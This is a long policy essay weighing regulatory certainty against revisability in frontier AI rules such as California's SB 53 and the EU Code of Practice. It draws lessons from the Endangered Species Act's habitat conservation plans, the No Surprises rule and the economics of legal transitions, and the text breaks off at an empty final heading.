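# Regulatory certainty and revisability in frontier AI rules, with lessons from environmental adaptive management

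## What is the conflict, and why compare AI rules with habitat plans?

Regulatory certainty is a regulated party's ability to know what it must do, and what that will cost, over a stated period. Revisability is the power of a regulator or legislature to change a rule, or how it is applied, when evidence changes. Most regulation trades some of one for more of the other. This trade-off is harder than usual for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because the companies that train these models invest years ahead, while knowledge of what the models can do changes from month to month.

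The same conflict has existed in United States endangered species law since the 1980s. Agencies came to promise landowners that an agreed conservation plan would bring "no surprises", but they also committed to adapting those plans as evidence came in. That record is now long enough to be useful to people writing AI rules.

The AI rules are recent. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both address catastrophic risks. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, both require the developers they cover to assess and manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, from cyberattacks, and from systems that escape human control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report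 an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with frontier safety statutes by August 2026, and noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. It also reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, which leaves the government free to revise its approach but gives developers almost no certainty.

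### A rule that turns out too weak

Suppose a developer builds its safety programme in 2026 to satisfy SB 53. It writes a safety framework, a document that states which model abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. (METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.) It hires evaluators, buys computing time, and chooses a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons, which every new model must pass before release. Then it budgets for its next two models on the assumption that compliance will cost the same. A year later, outside researchers show that a model that passed the test will give the dangerous help after a few days of cheap retraining, so the rule was too weak even though the developer obeyed it.

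If the legislature now tightens the rule, the developer must replace tests it has just paid for and perhaps hold back a finished model. It may then spend less on complying with the next rule. If the legislature leaves the rule alone, the public remains exposed to a known danger.

Careful drafting can shift this problem but not remove it. A specific rule, such as an order to follow a named test protocol, gives more certainty and is easier to enforce, as *From Principles to Rules* points out, but it can become outdated quickly and lead to box-ticking. A broad principle, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, can outlast new evidence because it specifies less of what the developer must do. The EU code has elements of both. Its signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) reads as a duty to meet and exceed best practice, so the text can stay the same for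 years while the duty becomes more demanding.

Loosening a rule upsets plans too. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act, which was not yet fully in force. A company that had spent money early to comply might then have paid for something its slower rivals could skip. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser discuss the episode in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. They regard revision as a proper part of regulating any field that keeps changing, but add that it is difficult in practice because political agreement is hard to reach, so rules tend to stay in place after the evidence has changed.

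### What "certainty" can mean

A developer that asks for certainty could want any of four things. The first is stable requirements, with duties and tests that stay the same for, say, five years. The second is a known maximum cost, so that duties may change but the state will not make the developer spend more than an agreed amount. The third is a known procedure for change, so that duties and costs may both change but the developer knows who can change them, on what evidence and after how much notice. The fourth is protection from penalties for past conduct, so that the state cannot punish the developer for releasing a model in compliance with the old rule.

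In the invented case, each of these would affect the better test differently. A promise of stable requirements would block it until the five years ended. A cost ceiling would allow it if somebody else paid the excess or the developer could drop an older duty to stay under the ceiling. A known procedure would allow it after a delay. Protection for past conduct would not delay the new test, but it leaves open what should happen to the model already on the market. The promise to landowners was mainly a ceiling on cost, and treating it as a promise that nothing would change causes much confusion.

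It also matters who receives the promise. A legislature that amends SB 53 changes a general rule for every developer the statute covers. A regulator that tells one permit holder "do these things for thirty years and we will ask for no more" gives an individual assurance. The regulator can keep or break that assurance whether or not the general rule changes. Understanding a very recent example from endangered species law requires a few terms.

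### Take, permits and habitat plans

The *Prohibited acts* section of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it unlawful to "take" an endangered animal, which includes hunting, killing, capturing or "harming" it. For half a century, the Act restricted the use of private land mainly through the word "harm". In 1975 the US Fish and Wildlife Service defined harm to include damage to habitat. In 1981 it narrowed the definition to habitat change that actually kills or injures wildlife, for example by disrupting breeding or feeding, and the Supreme Court upheld this reading in 1995. A landowner could therefore break the law by cutting down a forest where endangered birds nested.

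In 1982 Congress created the incidental take permit, which allows a person to harm protected animals in the course of an otherwise lawful activity, such as logging or building houses. The applicant must submit a conservation plan, known as a habitat conservation plan or HCP. It has to state the likely impact, the steps that will minimise and mitigate it, the money available for those steps, and the alternatives the applicant considered and rejected. Two agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service (together "the Services"), issue the permits. They must grant one if, after public comment, they find among other things that the applicant will reduce the impact "to the maximum extent practicable" and that the taking will not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild. Separately, no federal agency, including the Services,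 may approve an action likely to cause jeopardy, meaning a threat to a protected species' continued existence.

The statute also requires the Services to revoke a permit when its holder breaks the terms. That clause does not apply to a holder who, like the developer in the invented case, complies with a plan that proves too weak.

*Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults* (Karkkainen 2003) describes the ban and the permit as parts of one mechanism. The ban is a "penalty default", a harsh rule that applies unless the parties agree on something better. It gives the landowner a reason to bargain and to produce the surveys and proposals that a bargain requires. On this account, the system depends on the deal being worth more to the landowner than the default, so the Services had a motive to make the deal more attractive by adding assurances.

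In July 2026 the Services rescinded the old definition of "harm", concluding that it did not match the statute's best meaning (*Rescinding the Definition of "Harm" Under the Endangered Species Act*, Federal Register, 2026). Since 14 September 2026, on their reading, habitat change alone no longer counts as take, so a private landowner needs neither a permit nor a plan for it. But the Services declined to reopen permits already issued. They reasoned that existing HCP regulations assure permit holders against additional demands, and that what those regulations centrally offer is "repose and certainty".

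The assurances were easy to honor in this case because the new rule requires less of permit holders. The Services noted that a holder mitigating only for habitat damage might choose to give up the permit and stop paying. A change that required more of permit holders would have made the assurances much harder to honor. The rescission may not last. The National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) reported three lawsuits within days of the rule's publication, and the Justice Department was defending the rule in October, as Fortozo (2026) reported in *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*.

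### How a US agency changes a rule

The same episode shows how American agencies normally adopt, amend or repeal rules, through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, invites the public to respond, and considers the responses before it decides. The Services published their proposal on 17 April 2025 and received about 358,000 comments by the 19 May deadline. They refused requests for hearings and for more time, grouped the substantive comments, published their answers, and issued the final rule on 14 July 2026. The agencies wanted the change and it required no new science, but it still took just under seventeen months from proposal to legal effect, a period in which a frontier developer may release several models.

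Courts generally review only final agency action, the step that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences, not drafts or interim studies. Opponents of the April 2025 proposal therefore could not sue until the July 2026 rule. This requirement is awkward to apply to a regulator that plans to keep adjusting, because it may be hard to tell when its decisions are complete.

Once a case is ripe, courts usually apply arbitrary and capricious review. The judge asks whether the agency's decision has a reasoned basis in the record (the evidence and comments it had before it), not whether it chose the best policy. An agency may change its position, but if people have relied on the old one, it must consider that reliance and explain its decision. Reliance alone does not prevent the change. The Services acknowledged such reliance on the definition of harm and concluded that it did not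 outweigh the need to repeal an unlawful rule.

Courts review questions of law more strictly. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute and instead determine the single best reading themselves. Agencies therefore have less room to respond to new evidence by reinterpreting an old statute.

### Adaptive management

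Most of the literature on the idea that agencies should expect to revise their decisions goes back to *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978). The book criticized the environmental impact study, a single large prediction that experts made before a project and seldom revisited. Holling and colleagues thought that no amount of data would eliminate uncertainty about an ecosystem, and that people had always coped with the unknown by trial and error. But trial and error works only if the experiment does not destroy the experimenter or do irreversible damage, and the experimenter is willing to start again. They argued that modern projects increasingly fail these conditions, partly because the capital and prestige invested in an error may make it permanent even when it could in principle be reversed.

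*Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a plain-language summary from IIASA, the research institute that published the book in its own series, describes how engineers diverted the Santee River in the south-eastern United States into Charleston Harbor. The diversion failed to improve the flushing of silt and created a stagnant layer of salt water that trapped the silt and raised dredging costs. It also generated electricity, so putting the river back was politically impractical.

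Adaptive management is the proposed remedy: set goals, act, monitor the results and adjust the action, in repeated cycles. The fullest short account comes from a National Research Council committee that studied the Klamath River basin, on the border of Oregon and California, where farmers, tribes and fishing interests had fought for decades over water that endangered fish also needed. Its 2004 report, in the chapter *Adaptive Management for Ecosystem Restoration in the Klamath Basin*, breaks the cycle into eight steps:

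1. Define the problem, such as the loss of habitat that a listed species depends on.
2. Set goals and objectives, for example the recovery of the species at the lowest social or economic cost.
3. Establish the baseline, the past and present condition against which to measure progress.
4. Build conceptual models that turn broad goals into a few measurable indicators.
5. Select actions, and prefer the cheaper where two would work.
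6. Carry them out, with a named group of scientists and managers responsible for the criteria and procedures.
7. Monitor how the ecosystem responds.
8. Evaluate the results against the baseline and propose remedies, which may mean a new experiment or a wholly new strategy.

Because the baseline and indicators come before the action, later data can show that the plan was wrong. The committee contrasted this with two habits it found in the basin. Deferred action means changing nothing until the science is complete. Losses may grow in the meantime, and the committee remarked that opponents of change are often the strongest advocates of deferral. Crisis management means acting without measuring, so nobody can tell afterward whether the action helped. The basin had seen useful experiments, some of them accidental, but in many cases the monitoring was too limited to support any conclusion.

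Adaptive management has a passive and an active form, a distinction that Karkkainen takes from the fisheries biologist Carl Walters. A passive manager picks the policy that looks best, watches key indicators closely and adjusts. An active manager designs the policy as an experiment to test a hypothesis. On a dammed river, a passive manager would release the flow that seems best for the fish and count them each year, while an active manager would deliberately vary the flow to learn which level is best. The Services' own policy for HCPs, quoted in Ruhl and Fischman's *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), accepts both forms. Managers learn more from the active form, but the permit holder has to accept deliberate variation, which a landowner with a fixed budget has reason to resist. Even the passive form requires more discipline than agencies have often shown, and Ruhl and Fischman call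 the diluted version "a/m-lite".

Regulated parties are not alone in being uneasy about agencies' freedom to adapt. Karkkainen reports that lawyers and environmental groups worry that, without fixed and enforceable standards, an agency may use that freedom to give way under pressure.

### Why the two fields are comparable

*Adaptive Management in the Courts* describes a difficulty in managing rivers and forests that arises wherever a regulator must approve something before understanding it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which covers fields from climate to AI, lists four features that emerging technologies often share: little initial information, continual change, the possibility of extreme outcomes, and parties who react to the regulation itself, for instance by circumventing it. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default, with periodic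 review.

Habitat plans raise a similar enough problem to be a useful comparison. A biologist who approves a plan does not know how a population will respond to losing part of its range, much as an evaluator who passes a model does not know everything users will get it to do. In both cases the private party has to commit money before this is known, whether to timber rotations and housing developments or to data centres and training runs. The most informative evidence tends to come after approval, from field surveys or from models in use, when tightening the terms has become expensive for the party that relied on them. The comparison has limits, since a model can be copied and altered far faster than a forest can grow or be cut down. But frontier AI rules are new, while habitat plans have produced some three decades of permits, monitoring reports and lawsuits under a government that promised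 to hold its demands steady and to keep learning.

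## What is a promise of stable rules worth, and what does it cost?

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. A government that promises stable rules faces this problem. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account, and one of its examples is the patent. Before an invention exists, the government should promise the inventor a monopoly, because the promise makes the research worth paying for. Once the invention exists, it is efficient to refuse the patent and let everybody make the product. Inventors know this, so they will do less research unless something holds the government to its promise.

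Kydland and Prescott suspected that the oil industry of the 1970s had the same problem. A tax on the oil companies' "excessive" profits could not affect decisions already made, as its supporters argued, but companies that expected more such taxes, or price controls, would invest less in new sources of oil.

Private parties make a decision x₁ now, the government sets a policy π₂ later, and social welfare S depends on both. A government that decides afresh treats x₁ as fixed and picks the best π₂ given x₁. But private parties chose x₁ based on the π₂ they expected, so the government has left out the effect of π₂ on x₁ multiplied by the effect of x₁ on S. Deciding afresh gives the best result only if one of those two effects is zero.

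A frontier developer is in the inventor's position once it has built a data centre and trained a model. It cannot get the money back, so even a sensible, well-meaning regulator may be tempted to impose duties that would have looked too expensive before the money was spent. A developer that foresees this will invest less.

Kydland and Prescott, who made the classic case for commitment, proposed simple rules that are slow to change except in emergencies. Congress might, for instance, legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can also set different responses in advance for different events. A regulator could bind itself to tighten a safety rule whenever a stated test result appears, and otherwise to leave it alone.

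### The value of waiting

The case for keeping options open comes from research on irreversible decisions, including Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 article on environmental preservation and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Shavell (2008) summarizes the main point in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*: it is better to put off an irreversible step until the uncertainty is resolved, so one should not cut down a forest before learning its environmental value.

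A firm can reason in the same way about an unsettled rule. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will earn 130 (all figures are invented and in millions of dollars). There is a 20% chance that the regulator will tighten the rule next year, which would cost the firm another 100. Building now brings an expected profit of 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the rule has held, its expected profit is 0.8 × 30 = 24. So it waits, even though building now would be profitable on average. With a believable promise that it will not have to bear the extra 100, the firm earns a certain 30 by building now and has no reason to wait. Competition weakens the incentive to wait, because the firm may lose customers to a rival during the delay. If delay costs the firm more than 14, it builds at once even without the promise.

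The regulator has an option as well, namely the power to tighten. For the public, a binding promise of stability is the irreversible step.

### What the power to tighten is worth

Let p be the probability that evidence of danger arrives, L the harm that follows if nobody acts on it, and c the developer's cost of complying with a tighter rule that prevents the harm. If the regulator cannot tighten the rule, the expected loss is pL. If it can, it does so when the evidence arrives, and the expected cost is pc. The power to tighten is therefore worth p(L − c). With p = 0.2, L = 500 and c = 100, it is worth 0.2 × 400 = 80.

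The regulator could promise this developer never to tighten the rules (a freeze), or promise to pay the developer's cost of complying if it does tighten them (a reimbursement promise).

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost | Public's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Freeze | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reimbursement, with money set aside | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reimbursement, with no money set aside | 0 | 100 | 100 |

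The freeze gives up the whole 80. Reimbursement keeps the 80 and moves an expected 20 from the public to the developer. The freeze costs the public five times as much as reimbursement but saves the developer the same 20, so a developer that could have reimbursement gains nothing extra by asking for a freeze.

In the last row of the table, the regulator has promised not to charge the developer for a rule change, but when evidence for a tighter rule arrives, no budget contains the 100 needed to pay for it. The regulator can neither bill the developer nor pay the cost itself, so the old rule stays and the harm follows. An unfunded promise to reimburse the developer therefore has the same effect as a promise to freeze the rule. If the money is available with probability f, the power to tighten the rule is worth f × 80, or 40 when f is 0.5.

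The regulator needs to set aside more than the average cost. If it has made this promise to ten developers, it expects to pay 200 in total. But the developers build similar models, so a newly discovered danger may well affect all ten at once. The regulator would then owe 1,000, and a fund of 200 would cover only two developers.

The figure of 80 also depends on the tighter rule preventing all of the harm. If it prevents only a share r, the power is worth p(rL − c), which falls to zero when r is 0.2. L is usually the number that people know least about.

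### Keeping options open in AI policy

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply the option argument to AI. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody yet knows what rules that would require, and building a competent regulator takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model evaluations, technical staff, and definitions that an agency can update. They think even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth the money.

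Much of what they want in return is information, which might be worth a lot, as the worked example suggests. The power to tighten the rules is worth 80 only if the regulator learns of the danger in time. If the regulator misses half of all dangers, that power is worth 40, and better reporting could add up to another 40.

Winter and Bullock also give an example of certainty that would have made a rule harder to revise. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Earlier drafts had used a definition that was easier to update. They think the fixed figure was probably added to assure startups that the law would reach only very large businesses. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a state-of-the-art model at the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run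 of the model R1 was built on. If SB 1047 had become law, it would not have covered models that cheap until the legislature passed another bill.

Their claim that optionality costs developers almost nothing is less convincing. They observe that a proposed federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. But that counts only the cost of complying with the rule, and leaves out the effect Kydland and Prescott described, in which people respond today to what they expect the government to do later. A developer that watches the government assemble staff, data and legal authority has some reason to expect tighter rules.

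Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government will still regulate once it becomes alarmed, and will do it badly. If haste doubled the cost of tightening to 200, the developer's expected cost would rise from 20 to 40, so it would benefit from the government being prepared. This argument holds only if the government would have tightened the rules even without preparing. Winter and Bullock concede that an agency with new powers might use them too early, and they look to elected bodies to restrain it.

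### When a promise brings people in

So far the developer has taken part regardless of what the regulator promised. The case for a promise is stronger when some parties would stay out without one.

Suppose a developer's project would earn it 15 before any tightening, and its expected cost from tightening is 20. Without a promise, it does not go ahead. Its participation is worth V to the public, leaving the danger aside. The public gains V − 20 if the developer comes in with a promise of reimbursement, and V − 100 if it comes in with a freeze. Reimbursement is therefore worth offering if V is above 20, and a freeze only if V is above 100.

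This developer does not need full reimbursement. If the state agreed to pay 30 of the 100, the developer's expected cost would fall to 14, just below its profit of 15, and the expected public cost would be 6.

A promise made to everybody also benefits those who would have joined without it. If ten developers receive full reimbursement and eight of them would have joined anyway, the public spends an expected 200 to gain two participants, and each of the two has to be worth more than 100 for the promise to be worthwhile. The value of a general promise therefore depends on how many parties join because of it, which one can learn only from experience.

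Shavell doubts that encouraging participation is a good argument for stable law. A firm that meets a legal standard does not pay for the harm it still causes, so too many firms already take part in harmful activities. If the fear of stricter standards keeps some of them out, that is probably good, as long as the standards are sound.

This seems right about a promise made to anyone who trains a frontier model. It is less convincing when the promise rewards joining something protective, as when a landowner agrees to manage habitat or a developer opens its models to outside testers it could lawfully have refused. Its strength depends on whether V comes from the risky activity or from the safeguards.

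### Does protection reward the wrong investments?

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, objected more generally to protecting people from legal change. Uncertainty about what the government will do is in many respects like other uncertainty, which society normally leaves to the market. Relief from a new law therefore has the same defect as free flood relief. Kydland and Prescott had also used floods as an example, arguing that people will build houses on a flood plain if they know the government will then build levees. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, develops the comparison. An owner who keeps the profits in dry years and collects compensation in wet ones invests too much where floods are likely. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects compensation for a ban produces too much of a product that the government is likely to ban.

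Suppose a developer can choose between a fast design that earns 60 and a guarded one that earns 50. A tighter rule would cost the developer 100 with the fast design but only 10 with the guarded one, which already has most of the safeguards. If the probability of the tighter rule is p = 0.2, the expected profits are 40 and 48, so an unprotected developer chooses the guarded design. With full reimbursement, the expected profits are 60 and 50, so it chooses the fast one. The public then expects to pay 20, and the developer and the public together are 8 worse off than with the guarded design.

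Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, proves the general result that compensating investors for policy changes leads them to overinvest. If a policy change has probability p, the state compensates a share g of the resulting loss, and an extra dollar of investment increases that loss by m, the investor keeps investing until the expected return on the last dollar, before compensation, is −pgm. The efficient stopping point is zero. With full compensation (g = 1), p = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the last dollar loses ten cents on average. The model includes private insurance, and government relief remains inefficient even where that insurance is imperfect.

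Exemptions, delays and phase-ins distort the original investment just as cash compensation does. Kaplow nevertheless ranks cash above the others on incentives, because it lets the new rule take effect. An exemption for existing activity, often called grandfathering, lets that activity continue, and a delay also allows new activity under the old rule. Cash, however, requires someone to work out how much each party has lost.

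Developers might answer that they relied on the old rule. Kaplow considers that argument circular because people can reasonably expect protection only where it is customary, so their expectations cannot settle whether the government should provide it.

One better reply is that Kaplow's welfare results assume the government changes its rules only when it should. When a change is bad, protection that reduces its effect does good. A regulator that ignores developers' costs might impose costs of 100 on them to prevent a harm of 60, and having to reimburse them could stop it from doing so. Kaplow accepts that such effects matter but doubts this remedy, because agencies do not collect the benefits of their rules either. An agency that had to pay all the costs and received none of the benefits might regulate too little.

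Another difficulty is that a policy of no relief is itself time-inconsistent. The government would like to announce that it will compensate nobody, then help the losers once the rules change, but Kaplow notes that people would presumably stop believing the announcement. By 2010 the debate had moved somewhat away from a general presumption against relief. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, reported that scholars now accepted relief in some settings but had hardly asked which institution should decide when to grant it.

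Shavell gives the most exact account of when an exemption is efficient. In his example, a firm has installed a safety device that holds the risk of an accident at 7%, and then learns that an accident would cost $700,000. A better device would cut the risk to 5%, which reduces expected losses by $14,000, but it costs $20,000. The firm should therefore keep its old device, although a new firm with no device should buy the better one. If an accident would instead cost $900,000, the right device for that danger costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4%. This reduces expected losses by $27,000, so the old firm should switch too.

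Exempting developers from a rule change makes sense if the change would cost more (c) than the additional harm it would prevent (L). Promising an exemption in that case gives up nothing, because a sensible regulator would not have tightened the rules anyway. In the worked example, L is five times c, so an exemption would be a mistake.

Shavell's argument covers only precautions that last, such as equipment or trained staff. It does not justify exempting a firm from a new rule about how often to inspect its tanks. For an AI developer, the physical security of a data centre is durable in this sense, but the developer can change how often it runs safety tests from one month to the next. The case for an exemption also tends to weaken over time. The Clean Air Act exempted power plants built before 1970 from the stricter standards for newer ones, with no time limit, and more than three decades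 later those plants still produced most of the air pollution from American power generation. Shavell thinks Congress should have limited the exemption's duration or required evidence for continuing it.

Shavell replies that Kaplow's objection applies mainly to taxes and strict liability, where a firm pays for whatever harm it does. Under a regulatory standard, the regulator exempts a firm only when a change would be wasteful, so the exemption does not obstruct useful change. The exemption also cannot distort the firm's earlier choice of device, because the law prescribed it.

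That last step is hard to apply to frontier AI. SB 53 leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, and they still largely make choices like the one between the fast and the guarded design. Shavell concedes that exemptions can influence whatever the standard does not control. Kaplow's objection therefore applies more strongly to an assurance given under a broad AI rule than to an exemption for a factory that bought the required smoke scrubber.

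### Broad principles and specific rules

A rule's wording also affects how well a developer can predict what it will require. *From Principles to Rules* describes a scale from broad principles to narrow instructions, such as an order to fine-tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers. The right place on the scale may differ between requirements and may change over time.

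A specific rule gives certainty only until the next amendment. Under a broad principle, the developer has to guess what the regulator will accept next year. In the worked example, a regulator that enforces a duty to be "safe" could demand the new test, at a cost of 100, without amending anything, by deciding that a safe developer would run it. The regulator keeps the power to tighten, and the 80 that goes with it, without waiting for new legislation.

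A broad principle also makes a promise of stability hard to enforce. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. A promise to reimburse any cost above an agreed level likewise needs a record of what the parties agreed. Under a broad principle, the regulator can maintain that a newly requested test was always required. The developer then pays for the test, and the regulator has technically kept its promise.

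*From Principles to Rules* nonetheless recommends starting with principles for most requirements, under close oversight, while regulators urgently build their expertise. More specific rules would follow. It argues that safety practices are still immature, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. Developers would therefore have the least certainty in the early years, when they are making some of their largest commitments.

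The recommendation rests partly on an explicit assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Kaplow's work gives this some support, since shareholders with diversified portfolios can bear the risk of a rule change much as they bear other business risks. But the firm in the data-centre example held back even though it was not averse to risk, because waiting was more profitable. The assumption is safest for developers in a close race, who lose too much by waiting, and weakest for a company still deciding whether to enter the field.

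## What did the No Surprises rule promise, and what could still change?

In the 1980s, landowners were slow to seek habitat conservation plans, largely because they could not tell what a plan would eventually cost them. According to Fisher's *Habitat Conservation Planning Under the Endangered Species Act* (1996), the Fish and Wildlife Service approved only eleven plans between 1982 and 1991. Late in that period, the agency was adding an average of 44 species a year to the endangered list. Preparing an application typically cost $50,000 to $100,000 a year, and a landowner who had paid for one could still face new demands when the government listed another species.

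### From San Bruno Mountain to the 1994 policy

Congress took the idea of habitat plans from a local bargain in California. Landowners and local governments around San Bruno Mountain, in San Mateo County, had worked out a plan to protect the habitat of two listed butterflies while allowing some development. Fisher recounts that legislators believed the plan would remove exotic plants that were crowding out the ones the butterflies needed. A plan that allowed some harm could therefore leave a species better off than a ban that left the land unmanaged.

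The 1982 amendments created the incidental take permit, and their conference report supported both certainty for permit holders and later revision of their plans. It contemplated permits of 30 years or more, because developers and their lenders might spend millions of dollars on a plan and needed a permit that lasted as long as the project. The government was to impose further mitigation only in accordance with the plan's terms, even for species not yet on the endangered list, as long as the plan treated them as if they were. But information might change and a plan might need revision, so the report said every long-term plan should contain a procedure for "unforeseen circumstances". It did not explain what counted as unforeseen or who would pay. Fisher thought this recreated the uncertainty that long permits were supposed to remove.

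These assurances appeared in the report, not in the permit criteria that Congress enacted. The Clinton administration turned them into a policy on 11 August 1994. In the Department of the Interior's *Administration's New Assurance Policy Tells Landowners* (1994), Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt summed it up as "a deal is a deal", meaning that the government would not come back in ten years to ask for more money or land, even if the species' needs had changed. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, large Californian developers and western water utilities welcomed the policy. Michael Bean of the Environmental Defense Fund, who expected it to encourage more plans, welcomed it too. Babbitt also had a political reason to act, since opposition to the Endangered Species Act was growing in Congress.

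Despite its name, the No Surprises policy let agencies require changes within the habitat a plan had already set aside, or in its conservation programme, if they could show "extraordinary circumstances". They needed the permit holder's consent to require more money or to restrict land that the plan had released for development.

Opponents sued over how the agencies had adopted the policy, and the Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service settled by agreeing to put it through notice and comment. They published a proposed rule, *No Surprises Policy* (1997), in May 1997 and the final version, *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances ("No Surprises") Rule* (1998), on 23 February 1998. Babbitt argued in the announcement (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 1998) that more than 700 rare species lived on private property, so landowners needed a reason to protect them.

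### The rule's three cases

The rule sorts later events by whether planners could have anticipated them and, if so, whether the plan provides for them. Changed circumstances are changes affecting a species or area that planners can reasonably anticipate and plan for, such as a fire in a fire-prone area or the listing of a new species. Unforeseen circumstances are changes that planners could not reasonably have anticipated and that cause "a substantial and adverse change" in the status of a covered species. The Services' example was the eruption of Mount St. Helens.

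When changed circumstances arise and the plan provides for them, the permit holder must carry out the measures the plan sets for them. These may be expensive, but the holder agreed to them before receiving the permit.

If changed circumstances arise that the plan does not provide for, the Services cannot require measures beyond those in the plan without the holder's consent. This applies even if the planners simply overlooked a risk, such as fire.

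If unforeseen circumstances arise, the Services may require more measures, but only within the habitat already set aside or within the plan's "operating conservation program", the conservation work the parties agreed on. The measures must keep the plan's original terms as far as possible. Without the holder's consent, they cannot involve more land, water or money, or new restrictions on resources that the plan left available for use. For example, a plan might combine predator control with captive breeding. If research later showed that one worked much better than the other, the Services could ask the holder to shift effort towards it, as long as the holder's total costs did not rise.

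Oddly, this protects a permit holder more fully against events the planners should have foreseen than against events nobody could have foreseen. The Services can rearrange the existing programme after a true surprise, but after an oversight they need the holder's consent even for that, unless the plan already allows it. An applicant therefore has some reason to leave foreseeable hazards out of the plan, and the Services' main protection is to refuse a permit until the plan deals with them. The 1997 proposal would have let the Services make adjustments after an oversight too, because it defined unforeseen circumstances to include changes the planners simply had not anticipated.

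The Services have the burden of demonstrating that unforeseen circumstances exist. They must use the best scientific and commercial data available, document their findings, and consider at least six factors:

1. the size of the species' current range;
2. the percentage of that range that the plan adversely affects;
3. the percentage that the plan conserves;
4. the ecological significance of the part of the range that the plan affects;
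5. the level of knowledge about the species, and how specific the plan's programme for it is;
6. whether a failure to adopt more measures would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild.

Most of these factors measure how much the species depends on this particular plan, and none concerns how surprising the event was. The Services explained that if a species was declining rapidly, unforeseen circumstances would probably exist if the plan covered most of its range, but typically would not if the plan covered an insignificant part. It seems to follow that a species spread across a hundred small plans could collapse without the Services being able to adjust any of them on this ground.

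### Conditions on the promise

The assurances apply only to species that the permit names and the plan "adequately covers". A plan adequately covers a listed species if it meets the criteria for issuing a permit, and an unlisted species if it meets the criteria that would apply if that species were listed. Federal agencies cannot receive the assurances, and a private holder's assurances end when the permit does.

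The holder must also implement the plan properly, which means carrying out all its commitments and complying with the permit. The assurances lapse if the holder never puts a major component, such as the plan's funding, into effect. A plan for south-western San Diego County carried this risk because it relied on a proposed public bond, so the Services could shorten the list of species the permit covered if the bond failed.

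The proposed rule referred to a "properly functioning" plan. The final rule changed this to "properly implemented", which the Services said better reflected their intent. The proposed wording left room to argue that a plan is not functioning if its species keeps declining, and that the holder should then lose the assurances. Under the final wording, a holder who does everything the plan requires keeps the assurances even if the plan fails.

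### How adaptive management fits inside the promise

Several commenters argued that the promise would negate adaptive management, because nobody can plan for every adjustment in advance. The Services replied that an adaptive management clause is part of the agreement. A later change under that clause is not a surprise if the parties agreed beforehand on what could change and on what evidence. When the biological data had large gaps, the Services thought they could only refuse the permit or issue it with adaptive management and monitoring where the gaps warranted them.

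The current handbook for agency staff, from 2016, explains how a plan can allow later adjustments and still limit costs. According to its chapter with the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *HCP Conservation Strategy*, the plan should identify the range of possible adjustments in advance. That range limits what the Services may later require, so the applicant can estimate the cost before agreeing.

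Suppose a timber company agrees to leave trees standing within 50 feet of every stream, and to widen the strip to as much as 100 feet if the water becomes too warm for fish. The company does not know how wide the strip will be, but it can calculate the cost of the widest one. If later research shows that the fish need 150 feet, the agreement to widen the strip does not help the Services obtain the additional 50 feet.

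Such a clause also needs a trigger, meaning a measured threshold that requires a review or a stated action when it is crossed. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's handbook chapter *Monitoring and Adaptive Management* gives the example of Montana's Native Fish plan, which requires mitigation if stream temperature rises by 1.0°C. The chapter recommends that triggers lead to specific actions where possible, rather than to a general review. It also warns staff against using adaptive management to postpone disagreements that the parties could not resolve in negotiation. If the uncertainty and the possible harm are both large enough, the permit should perhaps not cover the species until scientists have done more research.

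This is narrower than the adaptive management proposed for the Klamath basin, which could lead to an entirely new strategy. A permit holder has to accept a new strategy only if it falls within the agreed range or costs nothing extra.

### Where the line between changed and unforeseen now falls

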